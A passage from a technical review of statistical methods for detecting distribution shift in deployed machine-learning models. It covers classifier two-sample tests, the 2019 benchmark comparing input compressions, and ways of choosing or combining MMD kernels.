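After an alarm, an engineer can sort the held-out deployment inputs by score and look at the highest-scoring ones. If the two samples are the same size, a score of 0.9 means that, by the classifier's estimate, such inputs are nine times as common in deployment as in the reference period.

Cheng and Cloninger tested how well this works by mixing computer-generated digits into real ones. In one trial, 100 of the 250 held-out images in the altered sample were fakes. About 90 of the 100 images that the neural network rated most suspicious were fakes, compared with about 60 for the witness function of a Gaussian kernel with a tuned width. Such a high success rate is only possible when the new inputs look different from the old ones. If the share of 5s rises from 10% to 30%, even a perfect classifier gives each 5 a score of only 0.75. No single 5 is suspicious, so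 the engineer has to notice that the top of the list consists entirely of 5s.

The reference inputs with the lowest scores show what has become rarer. Kübler and colleagues illustrate this with a sample of digits from which they removed the zeros. An engineer who looked only at recent images could easily overlook a missing group.

The classifier can also give clues about how the samples differ. For tabular data, random forests provide a measure of how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Hediger and colleagues record the largest importance of any feature after each reshuffle, and call a feature significant if its importance exceeds the 95th percentile of those values. In the example with two newly correlated features, the method identified exactly those two. When they introduced correlations of 0.4 among all five features, the test still detected the change, but no single feature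 was significant. For photographs of faces, Lopez-Paz and Oquab examined the weights of a small neural network and found that it separated positive from negative expressions by the eyebrows, smile lines and lips.

These clues can be incomplete. If a hospital installs a new scanner in the same month that its patients become older, the classifier may separate the samples by the scanner alone and learn nothing about age. After identifying one cause, an engineer should remove or balance it and run the test again.

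Accuracy is also a useful measure of the size of a shift. Like the KS test, a C2ST on very large samples raises alarms over trivial differences. With two million held-out inputs, the accuracy threshold for an alarm is only 50.06%. A team that sees 50.1% accuracy can reasonably ignore a tiny p-value, unless the cause is a rare but dangerous fault.

### Data, retraining and irrelevant cues

Training the classifier uses data that could have gone into the test. If a clinic splits 200 new scans a week evenly, it has only 100 for testing, and the other 100 may be too few to train a good image classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier can find complicated differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer inputs for the test. Kübler and colleagues use an even split by default but say that it is generally not optimal. Training a classifier on each half and testing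 it on the other would use all the data for both training and testing, but the results would be dependent, so the simple p-values would no longer apply.

The classifier also has to be trained on examples of the deployment inputs. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, contrast this with tests on the monitored model's outputs, which need no deployment images for training. A team that runs a C2ST every week therefore has to train a new classifier each time or reuse last week's. If it reused last week's, it could test all of this week's inputs without setting any aside for training, as long as the reference inputs in the test were not in the training data. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, but the test would only have power against changes similar to those in last week's data.

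Repeated measurements can cause false alarms. If one patient contributes ten scans and the split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, the classifier can learn to recognise the patient and so predict which sample the test scans came from. Its accuracy will exceed 50% even if the two groups of patients come from the same population. The split should therefore keep each patient's scans together, and any permutation should move them as a group.

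A classifier can also separate two samples by a difference that doesn't matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab had this problem when they used the C2ST to judge image generators. The generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in their images, so every test that worked directly on pixels could separate real from generated images almost perfectly, however good or bad the generated images looked. The distributions did differ, but the results were useless for ranking the generators.

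Monitoring data contain many irrelevant cues that a classifier can use to tell the two samples apart. A timestamp separates last year's inputs from this week's with 100% accuracy. A record number that increases over time does the same, and so may a change of file format or compression setting that has no effect on the monitored model. A more powerful classifier makes the problem worse because it can detect fainter cues. Before testing, a team should delete dates and identifiers and convert both samples to the same format with the same software. Near-perfect accuracy in an otherwise ordinary week is a reason to suspect an irrelevant cue.

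When Lopez-Paz and Oquab switched to running the tests on embeddings from a network already trained on photographs, the tests could distinguish good generators from poor ones. A monitoring team that does the same risks missing a change that matters, such as mild noise, because the embeddings may not capture it.

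## Compressing the inputs before testing, and the comparison of 2019

Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, and most of their variation is unrelated to the changes a monitoring team wants to detect. Many detectors therefore reduce each input to a few dozen numbers before testing. Rabanser and colleagues compared the main ways of doing this in 2019, and several later studies have rerun or extended their comparison.

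### Ways to compress an input

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** replaces the original features with weighted sums of them, called components:

1. Subtract each feature's average over a training set.
2. Find the direction in which the training data vary most. An input's position along it is the first component.
3. Among the directions at right angles to the first, find the one with the most variance, and continue in the same way.
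4. Keep the first K components and discard the rest.

**Sparse random projection** also computes K weighted sums, but it picks the weights at random and needs no training data. With D features, each weight has a 1/√D chance of being nonzero, and its sign is random, so each sum for a 3,072-number image uses about 55 of the numbers. The method roughly preserves distances between inputs. With 32 sums, a squared distance is typically off by about 25% if the two inputs differ in many features.

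An **autoencoder** is a neural network made of an encoder, which compresses an input to K numbers, and a decoder, which approximately rebuilds the input from them. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. A shift detector uses only the encoder. An *untrained* autoencoder has the same encoder with its random starting weights, so it works like a random projection that isn't limited to weighted sums.

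A classifier already in use can also compress the inputs, since it reduces each image to an estimated probability for each class. A test can compare either these probabilities or only the labels the classifier picks.

### What PCA can miss

A shift may lie in a direction that PCA discards. Suppose the data have two components with variances of 100 and 1, and we keep only the first, which retains 99% of the variance. If the mean of the second component shifts by three standard deviations, the first component does not change. A test on the first component therefore has no power against this shift, however many inputs there are. A KS test on the second component would usually detect it with ten inputs in each sample.

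Two thermometers outside the same building can behave like this. Their readings rise and fall together, which produces the large first component, and their small disagreements produce the second. If one thermometer starts to read 4.2 degrees too high, both components shift by 3, which is 0.3 standard deviations for the first and 3 for the second. A test on the first component's average would need about 175 readings per sample to detect the fault 80% of the time.

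Kuncheva and Faithfull (2014), in *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data*, argued for monitoring the principal components that vary least, because these are more sensitive to change. Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, supported this with proofs for two correlated features. The second component, which varies less, is more sensitive if only one mean shifts, if one variance rises, or in most cases if the correlation changes. The first is usually more sensitive if one variance falls, and always if two positively correlated features shift equally in the same direction.

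Tveten's simulations with 20 and 100 features gave the same result on average, but individual cases varied widely. The simulations used randomly generated correlations, which may not resemble those in real images. In photographs, the components that vary least are mostly fine detail and noise, so a test on them could easily flag a new compression setting.

### How the 2019 comparison worked

Rabanser and colleagues used two standard image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 by 32 pixels. From each collection, they set aside 10,000 images as the reference sample and altered another 10,000 to simulate a shift. They used the remaining images to fit the PCA and to train one of the autoencoders and an ordinary classifier.

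PCA, random projection and both autoencoders reduced each image to 32 numbers, while the classifier produced ten scores. For CIFAR-10, 32 principal components captured about 80% of the variance. The team tested each of these representations, and the raw pixels, with separate KS tests using a Bonferroni correction and with an MMD permutation test using a median-rule kernel. They also ran a chi-squared test on the predicted labels and a binomial test on the accuracy of a domain classifier.

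They simulated these shifts:

- **Noise.** They added random noise to the pixels with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.
- **Geometric changes.** They combined rotation, translation and zoom at three strengths. The mildest used 10 degrees, 5% and 10%, and the strongest used 90 degrees, 40% and 40%.
- **Adversarial changes.** They altered pixels slightly in a way calculated to make a classifier err.
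- **A missing class.** They removed some or all images of the first class, which is the digit 0 in MNIST and aeroplanes in CIFAR-10.
- **Combinations.** They applied medium geometric changes to a sample with a missing class, or to a sample containing only the first class.

Most of the shifts came in three versions, affecting 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. For the missing-class shift, the team removed those percentages of the class's images. They tested between 10 and 10,000 altered images at the 5% significance level, and repeated everything on five random splits of the data. They limited the MMD tests to 1,000 images because of the computing time.

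### Which combinations detected the most

The table gives the share of all simulated shifts that each combination detected:

| Representation | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | KS | 47% | 70% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | MMD | 38% | 59% |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 33% | 56% |
| PCA | MMD | 38% | 55% |
| Trained autoencoder | KS | 38% | 55% |
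| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% |
| Random projection | KS | 27% | 55% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 36% | 54% |
| PCA | KS | 36% | 54% |
| Random projection | MMD | 31% | 54% |
| Domain classifier | binomial | 21% | 51% |
| Output scores | MMD | 35% | 50% |
| Predicted labels | chi-squared | 22% | 46% |

Combining the classifier's output scores with KS tests worked best overall. This is convenient because a team that monitors a classifier already has its scores. Reducing the scores to labels discarded much of the information, as it did for domain classifiers.

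Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as the MMD despite the Bonferroni correction. But the better test depended on the representation. The MMD did better on the untrained autoencoder, while KS tests did much better on the output scores, probably because most scores are close to 0 or 1. A change from 0.0001 to 0.001 hardly affects the distances the MMD uses, but the KS test can detect it because it depends only on the order of the values.

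With 10,000 images, KS tests on the untrained autoencoder detected 77% of the shifts, nearly catching up with those on the output scores (79%). KS tests on principal components detected 63%, fewer than the same tests on raw pixels (72%). PCA had presumably discarded information needed to detect some of the shifts, so adding images could not reveal them.

### Easy and hard shifts

Detection rates varied much more between shifts than between methods:

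| Shift | KS on scores, 100 images | KS on scores, 1,000 | KS on scores, 10,000 | MMD on untrained autoencoder, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 3% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Moderate noise | 13% | 23% | 37% | 30% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Small geometric change | 30% | 70% | 93% | 63% |
| Medium geometric change | 67% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Large geometric change | 70% | 97% | 100% | 87% |
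| Adversarial change | 43% | 83% | 90% | 40% |
| Missing class | 7% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Missing class and medium geometric change | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| First class only and medium geometric change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even with 10,000 images, the KS tests on output scores detected faint noise barely more often than their 5% false-alarm rate. An automated domain classifier that Kübler and colleagues trained on the raw pixels detected it in 63% of runs with 1,000 images and 80% with 10,000. Scores that change little under such noise are good for the image classifier's accuracy but a poor way to monitor image quality. Adversarial changes are the opposite case, because they alter the pixels only slightly but the scores a lot.

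The results for the missing class follow from arithmetic. If all the zeros disappear, the share of images with a high score for "0" falls from 10% to nothing, a KS gap of about 0.10. With ten scores and 1,000 images in each sample, the corrected threshold is about 0.08, so the test should usually raise an alarm. If half of the zeros disappear, their share falls to 5.3% and the gap is about 0.05, which is below the threshold for 1,000 images but well above the threshold of 0.024 for 10,000. If a tenth of the zeros disappear, the gap is 0.01, below both thresholds. The test should therefore detect about one of the three versions with 1,000 images and two with 10,000, close to the observed rates of 40% and 70%.

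KS tests on the output scores detected more shifts when a larger share of the images was affected. With 100 images, they detected 25% of the shifts when 10% of the images were affected, 53% when half were and 64% when all were. With 1,000 images, the rates were 54%, 72% and 84%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when only a tenth of the inputs are abnormal.

They also grouped the shifts by strength. With 1,000 images, the same tests detected 40% of small shifts, 66% of medium ones and 96% of large ones. These groups partly reflect the type of shift, since the missing class counted as small and both combinations counted as large.

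To judge whether a shift was harmful, the team took the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the altered sample and checked the ordinary classifier's answers on them against the correct labels. This needs far fewer labels than checking the whole sample, but it can overstate the damage because these are the most unusual images. In one trial, the reference sample showed 100 objects from angles of 0 to 175 degrees, and the other sample showed them from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected the difference, but the ordinary classifier was about as accurate on both samples.

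### MNIST's own training and test sets differ

The team also compared the original training and test sets of several datasets, which researchers usually treat as random samples from the same distribution. The tests detected a difference between the two sets in MNIST. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked as most distinctive were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and those in the test set are more open and better centred.

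A KS comparison of the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Because the team chose the sixes after seeing the results, a stricter threshold is appropriate. A further correction for all ten digits would lower it to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is still far above the p-value.

The difference between MNIST's training and test sets did not harm the classifier. It may exist because MNIST's creators put different people's handwriting in each set. A monitoring team that uses an official test set as its reference sample could get alarms for a similar reason, even if nothing has changed since deployment.

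### Weaknesses of the ranking

The overall detection rates are averages over shifts that the researchers chose. Half of the ten types include geometric changes, which tests on the output scores detect well. Averaged over only the three noise levels and the missing class, KS tests on the scores detect 40% of the shifts with 1,000 images, and the MMD on the untrained autoencoder detects 42%. A team that worries mainly about sensor noise has little reason to follow the overall ranking.

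Each rate for one type of shift comes from about 30 runs (two collections, three settings and five splits). If those runs were independent, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, but they reuse the same images, so the true uncertainty is larger. Output scores' lead over the untrained autoencoder at 100 images, 47% against 43%, could easily be chance.

The comparison also put the MMD at a disadvantage by using a single kernel rule. Kübler and colleagues ran MMDAgg, a version that used Laplace kernels of several widths, on the same benchmark. It detected 43% of shifts with 100 images and 58% with 1,000, compared with 28% and 55% for the original MMD test on raw pixels. Better kernels can therefore provide much of the benefit that seemed to come from compression. The formula in the 2019 paper also departs from the usual median rule by dividing the squared distance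 by the median distance instead of by the square of the median. If the software did the same, the kernel was much narrower than usual wherever distances were large, and its effective width depended on the brightness scale.

Both collections consist of tiny images, and pooling them hides large differences. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reran three of the combinations (KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and the MMD on raw pixels), but not the two best. The new detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 at most.

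They also reported the results for each collection separately. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every combined shift on MNIST, but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. The MMD detected a missing class in 60% of runs on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. It detected 7% of adversarial changes to CIFAR-10, and both KS methods detected none. MNIST digits are bright strokes on an almost uniform background, so changes to them probably stand out more than changes to photographs.

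### Tables instead of images

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt found a different ranking in their 2021 study of 21 tabular datasets. For each dataset, they trained a random forest on 1,000 rows as the model to monitor, then compared samples of 10 to 2,000 rows. They measured accuracy over ten types of shift and one unchanged sample per dataset, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 9%.

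| Detector | 100 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| KS on output scores | 30% | 54% |
| KS on original features | 45% | 69% |
| Domain classifier | 44% | 66% |
| KS on features and scores, adjusted threshold | 54% | 75% |

The domain classifier and KS tests on the original features both beat the output scores, the reverse of the 2019 result. Compression helped less here because most of the tables had fewer than 50 columns and a single column often has a clear meaning. PCA followed by KS tests reached 51% with 1,000 rows, well below the tests on the original features. The domain classifier was a random forest, which usually needs fewer examples than Rabanser and colleagues' deep network.

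The detection rates with 1,000 rows show why combining detectors helped:

| Shift | Output scores | Original features | Domain classifier | Combined, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the largest class removed | 23% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| Small noise | 74% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Adversarial change (boundary attack) | 72% | 77% | 70% | 98% |
| Selection of rows near the average | 4% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
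| Selection of rows near the smallest class | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The output scores were better than the other single detectors when class proportions changed, and worse when the selection of rows depended on the features. The combined detector did well in both cases. Some of its advantage came from the adjusted threshold, which the single detectors in these tables did not have. Adding the model's predictions to the domain classifier's inputs did not help, and accuracy was 63% with 1,000 rows.

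Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt left out the MMD because the 2019 study had found it comparable to separate tests, so their results provide no evidence for or against that finding.

They also showed that output scores become less useful as the monitored model gets worse. Suppose a two-class model labels each class correctly with probability q. If the true share of the first class rises by 10 percentage points, the predicted share rises by only 10 × (2q − 1) points. That is 8 points for a model that is right 90% of the time and 2 points for one that is right 60% of the time. Detecting the same change with the weaker model takes about 16 times as much data. When the researchers replaced a growing share of their models' predictions with random ones, the tests lost power, especially against mild shifts. A team with a weak model should therefore test its input features as well.

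### Later benchmarks

In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv repeated part of the comparison on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. They used three networks, 15 random splits, and batches of 10 to 1,000 images, and calculated the AUC for whole batches instead of single inputs. With ResNet50 and batches of 1,000 images, KS tests on output scores reached an AUC of 1.00, while the MMD reached 0.85 on the scores and 0.83 on embeddings. With 10 images, the KS tests on the scores reached only 0.61, while the MMD on embeddings reached 0.75. The comparison at large batch sizes favours the KS tests because they used 49,000 reference images and the MMD used 1,000.

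When NeurIPS accepted the 2019 paper, the main objection was that Rabanser and colleagues had not compared two-sample tests with other approaches. Bar-Shalom and colleagues later made such a comparison. They proposed a detector that stores ten confidence thresholds from the reference data and raises an alarm if too few new images exceed them. With batches of 50, its AUC was at least 0.94 on all three networks, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for KS tests on the scores. It also takes almost no computing time, because it does not reread the reference images. But it responds only to falling confidence, so it would miss a shift towards images that the model classifies more confidently. None of the simulated shifts changed only the proportions of the classes.

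*A method to benchmark high-dimensional process drift detection* (2024) agrees with the 2019 figures for autoencoders. It used synthetic curves that imitate measurements from a manufacturing process, and 0.1% to 2% of the curves had changed. Detectors based on autoencoders were among the best, and those that tested the compressed numbers jointly did better than those that combined separate tests. In the 2019 study, the MMD, a joint test, had also beaten separate KS tests on the untrained autoencoder. Separate tests did better overall in that study because of their results on the output scores.

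The best test also depends on the kind of change. In simulations with normal distributions and 250 inputs per sample, *ASK-NN* (2026) found that the MMD was one of the two best methods when the mean shifted. When the variance changed, the ranking was quite different, and the paper's own nearest-neighbour test did best.

Simulated shifts may not resemble real ones, so Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. The accuracy of one network, ResNet18, fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections. They ran detectors from Alibi Detect and NannyML on the network's embeddings, in batches of 16 to 64 images. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test that adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative curves, detected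 the change consistently even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance missed most of the small batches. The results varied with the network and the collection. The detection rates cover only shifted batches, so a high rate could mean that a detector is sensitive or that it raises too many false alarms.

False alarms were the main problem when Pullu and colleagues moved from images to a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They added an artificial label and changed its relationship to the other columns partway through the table. The KS tests raised an alarm at every point checked, before and after the change, and the MMD on subsamples raised one at 98% of the unchanged points. Some columns resembled identifiers, and the researchers had compared blocks of consecutive rows instead of random samples. Such columns can differ completely between blocks even if nothing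 important has changed.

An MMD approximation with random Fourier features used all the rows of each recent block and did much better. It detected 80% of the strong changes with a false-alarm rate of about 3%, but it could not reliably detect changes that altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels. It was also the only test whose threshold the researchers had set using unchanged parts of the table. But a better threshold would not have made the KS tests work, because their statistic barely correlated with the size of the change.

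## Choosing the kernel, from the median rule to learned kernels

The MMD detects some changes easily and misses others, depending on its kernel. The 2019 comparison used a single Gaussian kernel and set its width by one rule. Other researchers have tried choosing the kernel from the data, which can greatly increase power but can also raise the false-alarm rate if done carelessly.

### Bandwidth and the median rule

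The **bandwidth** of a Gaussian kernel is its width, σ. Two inputs have a similarity of 0.61 if they are σ apart, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The bandwidth therefore determines what size of difference the test is most sensitive to.

If σ is much smaller than the gaps between inputs, almost every similarity is close to zero, and the result depends on the few pairs that lie close together. If σ is much larger than the spread of the data, the kernel is approximately 1 − d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs. With this approximation, the squared MMD reduces to the squared distance between the two means, divided by σ². A very wide Gaussian kernel therefore compares little more than the means, even though it is characteristic in theory.

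The **median rule** sets σ to the median distance between pairs of inputs in the pooled sample. A pair at that distance then has a similarity of about 0.61, which is not close to 0 or 1. The rule also preserves the permutation test's guarantee, because shuffling the labels does not change the pooled sample or its median distance. Researchers had used the rule for years before *MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) gave what they describe as the first formal justification for it.

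### Fine changes inside distant clusters

The median distance reflects the scale of the whole dataset, but a change can occur at a much smaller scale. Biggs and colleagues tested this with four round clusters of points, centred at (±20, ±20), each with a standard deviation of 1. In the second sample, one cluster had a larger standard deviation, such as 1.3.

Half of all pairs come from neighbouring clusters, whose centres are 40 apart, so the median rule gives σ ≈ 40. At that width, any two points in the same cluster are almost identical as far as the kernel is concerned. An approximate calculation shows how much this matters:

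| Bandwidth | Similarity of two points 2 apart | Inputs per sample for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 0.923 | 56,000 |
| 40 (median rule) | 0.999 | 100 million |

Real data can have this structure too. For example, a hospital's scans may form widely separated groups by scanner model, while the change affects only one model's scans.

Sometimes no single bandwidth works well. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with nine clusters, all round in one sample and each stretched into a different shape in the other. A Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way everywhere, so its bandwidth is a compromise between the clusters.

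### Maximising the estimated power

If the kernel matters this much, an obvious approach is to choose the one that gives the most power. For large samples of n inputs each, the power of the MMD test is approximately:

power ≈ Φ(√n × MMD²/s − r/(√n × s))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, s/√n is the standard deviation of the squared-MMD estimate when the distributions differ, and r/n is the alarm threshold. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks, so the most powerful kernel is approximately the one that maximises the ratio:

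J = MMD²/s

In the four-cluster example, J is about 0.055 for a bandwidth of 1 and 0.0002 for the median rule. Dividing by s is necessary because a large MMD alone does not show that a kernel is good. For example, multiplying every similarity by ten multiplies both the squared MMD and s by ten and leaves the test unchanged.

Gretton, Sejdinovic and colleagues introduced this approach in 2012 for the fast estimate that uses each input only once. Sutherland and colleagues extended it to the full MMD estimate in 2017. Both methods estimate J from the data because its true value is unknown.

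If the kernel is chosen by searching the data, the test must use different data. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that using the same inputs for both produces far too many false alarms, because the search also finds kernels that exaggerate chance differences. As with a domain classifier, the usual solution is to choose the kernel on one part of each sample and run the permutation test on the rest.

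### Deep kernels

Liu and colleagues used the same objective to train a **deep kernel**, which measures similarity partly through a neural network:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) × κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] × q(x, y)

The network φ turns each input into a list of features, and κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features. A second Gaussian kernel, q, compares the original inputs. The number ε, which is between 0 and 1, ensures that the kernel is characteristic even if the network gives different inputs the same features. Multiplying by q also prevents the kernel from treating inputs that are very far apart as similar.

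Training and testing work as follows:

1. Split both samples into a training part and a test part.
2. Compute the deep kernel on batches of training inputs and estimate J.
3. Adjust the network, ε and both bandwidths to increase J, and repeat.
4. Fix the kernel and run an ordinary MMD permutation test on the test part.

A classifier test learns its whole scoring function from the training data. A deep kernel learns only a way to measure similarity, and the MMD then estimates the witness function from the test data. This may help to explain why deep kernels often did better in the experiments. The table gives detection rates at the 5% level:

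| Comparison | Inputs per sample | Gaussian, optimised bandwidth | Domain classifier, mean scores | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and computer-generated digits | 400 | 36% | 71% | 99.6% |
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 3,000 | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 photographs | about 1,000 for testing | 32% | 53% | 74% |

The deep kernel had a large advantage on images but almost none on the particle data, which had only four features.

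CIFAR-10.1 is a useful test because its creators tried to reproduce CIFAR-10. They collected new photographs after many research teams had spent years evaluating classifiers on the original test set. Existing classifiers were noticeably less accurate on the new images, and a shift in the images was one possible explanation. The creators' domain-classifier test did not detect a difference. Liu and colleagues trained their kernel on 1,000 images from each set and tested it on the remaining thousand or so. Their results are strong evidence that the images differ.

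They also compared training objectives. Averaged over four datasets, the same form of deep kernel detected 76% of differences when they maximised J, 65% when they maximised the MMD alone, and 60% when they trained the network as a classifier. The benefit of maximising J may depend on the data, since Koch and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation did not help on their images.

Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges on the best kernel in the chosen family as the training data grow, if that kernel is unique and the optimisation succeeds. Their analysis also suggests using a smaller share of the data for training as the total increases. With small samples, the kernel can overfit the training data and perform poorly on the test data.

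### Combining kernels without splitting the data

Splitting the data reduces power because the test uses only part of it. For the linear-kernel test on mean shifts, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the sample size. A test with 80% power on all the data would have only about 34% on half of it. A kernel learned from the other half would have to double the signal-to-noise ratio just to make up for the loss.

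To avoid splitting the data, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, chose the kernel on the full sample and corrected the null distribution for that choice. Biggs and colleagues report that this test has low power in practice. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, which both use many kernels at once, have been more successful.

**MMDAgg**, which Schrab and colleagues introduced in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021), runs a separate test for each kernel and raises an alarm if any of them rejects the null hypothesis. It controls the overall false-alarm rate in these steps:

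1. Give each kernel a weight w, with weights that add up to 1.
2. Shuffle the labels many times and compute the MMD with every kernel after each shuffle.
3. For a trial value u, set each kernel's threshold so that it would raise a false alarm in a share u × w of shuffles.
4. Use a second set of shuffles to find the largest u at which no more than 5% of shuffles exceed any threshold.

With ten equally weighted kernels, u = 0.05 would give the Bonferroni correction, which tests each kernel at the 0.5% level. Kernels with similar bandwidths usually give similar results, so the second set of shuffles normally allows a larger u. If all ten kernels always agreed, u would be 0.5 and each would be tested at the full 5% level. The method therefore measures the dependence between tests, much like the adjusted threshold that Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt used for tests on features.

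**MMD-FUSE** combines the kernels into one statistic:

FUSE = (1/λ) × ln[(1/r) × Σ exp(λ × MMD²ₖ / √Nₖ)]

The sum covers r kernels. Nₖ, calculated from the squared similarities of all pairs in the pooled sample, puts the kernels on a comparable scale. In their experiments, Biggs and colleagues set λ to almost exactly n, the number of inputs in each sample.

The formula is a soft maximum, so the kernels with the largest values have the most influence. For example, if n is 500 and three kernels give normalised values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.012, the combined statistic is 0.0098, almost entirely because of the third kernel. If all three gave 0.012, the statistic would be 0.012, so the evidence is stronger when several kernels give high values.

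The false-alarm guarantee follows from the ordinary permutation argument, which holds for any statistic. The software recomputes the whole soft maximum after each shuffle and compares the original value with these. A kernel that produces a large value by chance is just as likely to do so after a shuffle, so the threshold accounts for having tried many kernels. MMD-FUSE is faster than MMDAgg because it needs only one set of shuffles.

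The kernels can depend on the data as long as the sample labels aren't used to choose them. Biggs and colleagues used Gaussian and Laplace kernels with bandwidths based on the range of distances in the pooled sample. A team could also train an autoencoder on the pooled inputs and apply the kernels to its compressed output, which requires training only once and no held-out data. But features learned without these labels may not reflect the change, whereas a deep kernel is trained to separate the two samples.

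### The price of using many kernels

Adding kernels can reduce power if most of them are unsuitable, because they add random variation to the result. Biggs and colleagues prove that the cost for MMD-FUSE grows at most with the logarithm of the number of kernels. For the version of the statistic without normalisation, their guarantee requires a sample size proportional to:

1/β + ln(1/α) + ln(r)

Here α is the significance level and β is the acceptable chance of missing the change. For α = 0.05, β = 0.2 and one kernel, the total is about 8. With ten kernels, it is 10.3, so the sample size needed for the guarantee rises by 29%. With 1,000 kernels, it rises by 86%. These are worst cases in which only one kernel detects the change, and the increase is smaller when several do. MMDAgg has no comparably simple formula for large collections, but experiments with up to 12,000 kernels showed no loss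 of power.

Biggs and colleagues also compared tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. The tests that split the data used about half of the images to learn a kernel or classifier, and the others used all 2,021 images from each set for testing:

| Test | Data split? | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-FUSE | no | 93.7% |
| MMDAgg | no | 88.3% |
| Deep kernel | yes | 74.4% |
| Gaussian kernel, median rule | no | 67.8% |
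| AutoML classifier | yes | 54.4% |
| Domain classifier, mean scores | yes | 52.9% |
| Domain classifier, accuracy | yes | 45.2% |
| Gaussian kernel, optimised bandwidth | yes | 31.6% |

The median rule had more than twice the detection rate of the optimised bandwidth (67.8% against 31.6%) because it used twice as much test data. By the rough formula above, halving the data alone would reduce 67.8% to about 28%, so optimising the bandwidth seems to have gained very little. The deep kernel gained enough from training to beat the median rule despite its smaller test set, but not enough to beat the combined kernels.

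CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,021 images in this comparison, so the tests that did not split the data used the same CIFAR-10.1 images in every repetition, and only the CIFAR-10 sample changed. The rates measure how reliably each test distinguishes this particular set of new photographs from CIFAR-10, and another set could produce a different ranking.

The ranking changed on photographs of galaxies, where Biggs and colleagues varied the share of one galaxy type. The deep kernel detected the change more often than MMD-FUSE or MMDAgg as the number of images increased. With enough images, researchers can train the network to distinguish the samples and still have plenty left for the test. But on simple synthetic data, the deep kernel usually did no better than an optimised Gaussian kernel.

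A monitoring team can train a deep kernel on last month's inputs and use it to test all of this month's, rather than splitting this month's inputs between training and testing. This has the same limitations as reusing a domain classifier. MMD-FUSE is a better default for a small weekly batch because it needs no training.

### Other ways to combine scales

*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines the MMD values from several kernels using a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for their variances and correlations. The resulting test had more power than MMDAgg against a range of simulated changes. This is plausible because ten kernels of nearly the same width provide little more evidence than one.

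Very small samples remain difficult. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (Terada, Ogio and colleagues, 2025) applied MMD-FUSE to samples of 10 to 90 inputs, adding kernels derived from quantum circuits to the usual Gaussian ones. With equal weights, the combination performed much like the Gaussian kernels alone, perhaps because the Gaussian kernels had larger values. Giving the quantum kernels more weight could greatly improve power on normally distributed data, but Gaussian kernels did better on skewed data. The researchers had no systematic way to choose the weights, so their best results may be hard to reproduce on a new problem.

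*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) replaces the usual MMD with a comparison borrowed from image generators. The test pairs every reference input with every deployment input and joins each pair by a path with random noise added along the way. If both samples come from one distribution, the points a quarter of the way along have the same distribution as those three quarters of the way along. The amount of noise acts like a bandwidth, and the test combines several noise levels without splitting the data. It matched or outperformed leading kernel tests in the paper's experiments.

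### Density ratios and narrow changes

Trying more bandwidths does not fix every weakness of the MMD. Ribero and colleagues therefore built tests from **f-divergences**, which measure how far the ratio of two densities departs from 1:

D(P, Q) = average over Q of f(p(x)/q(x))

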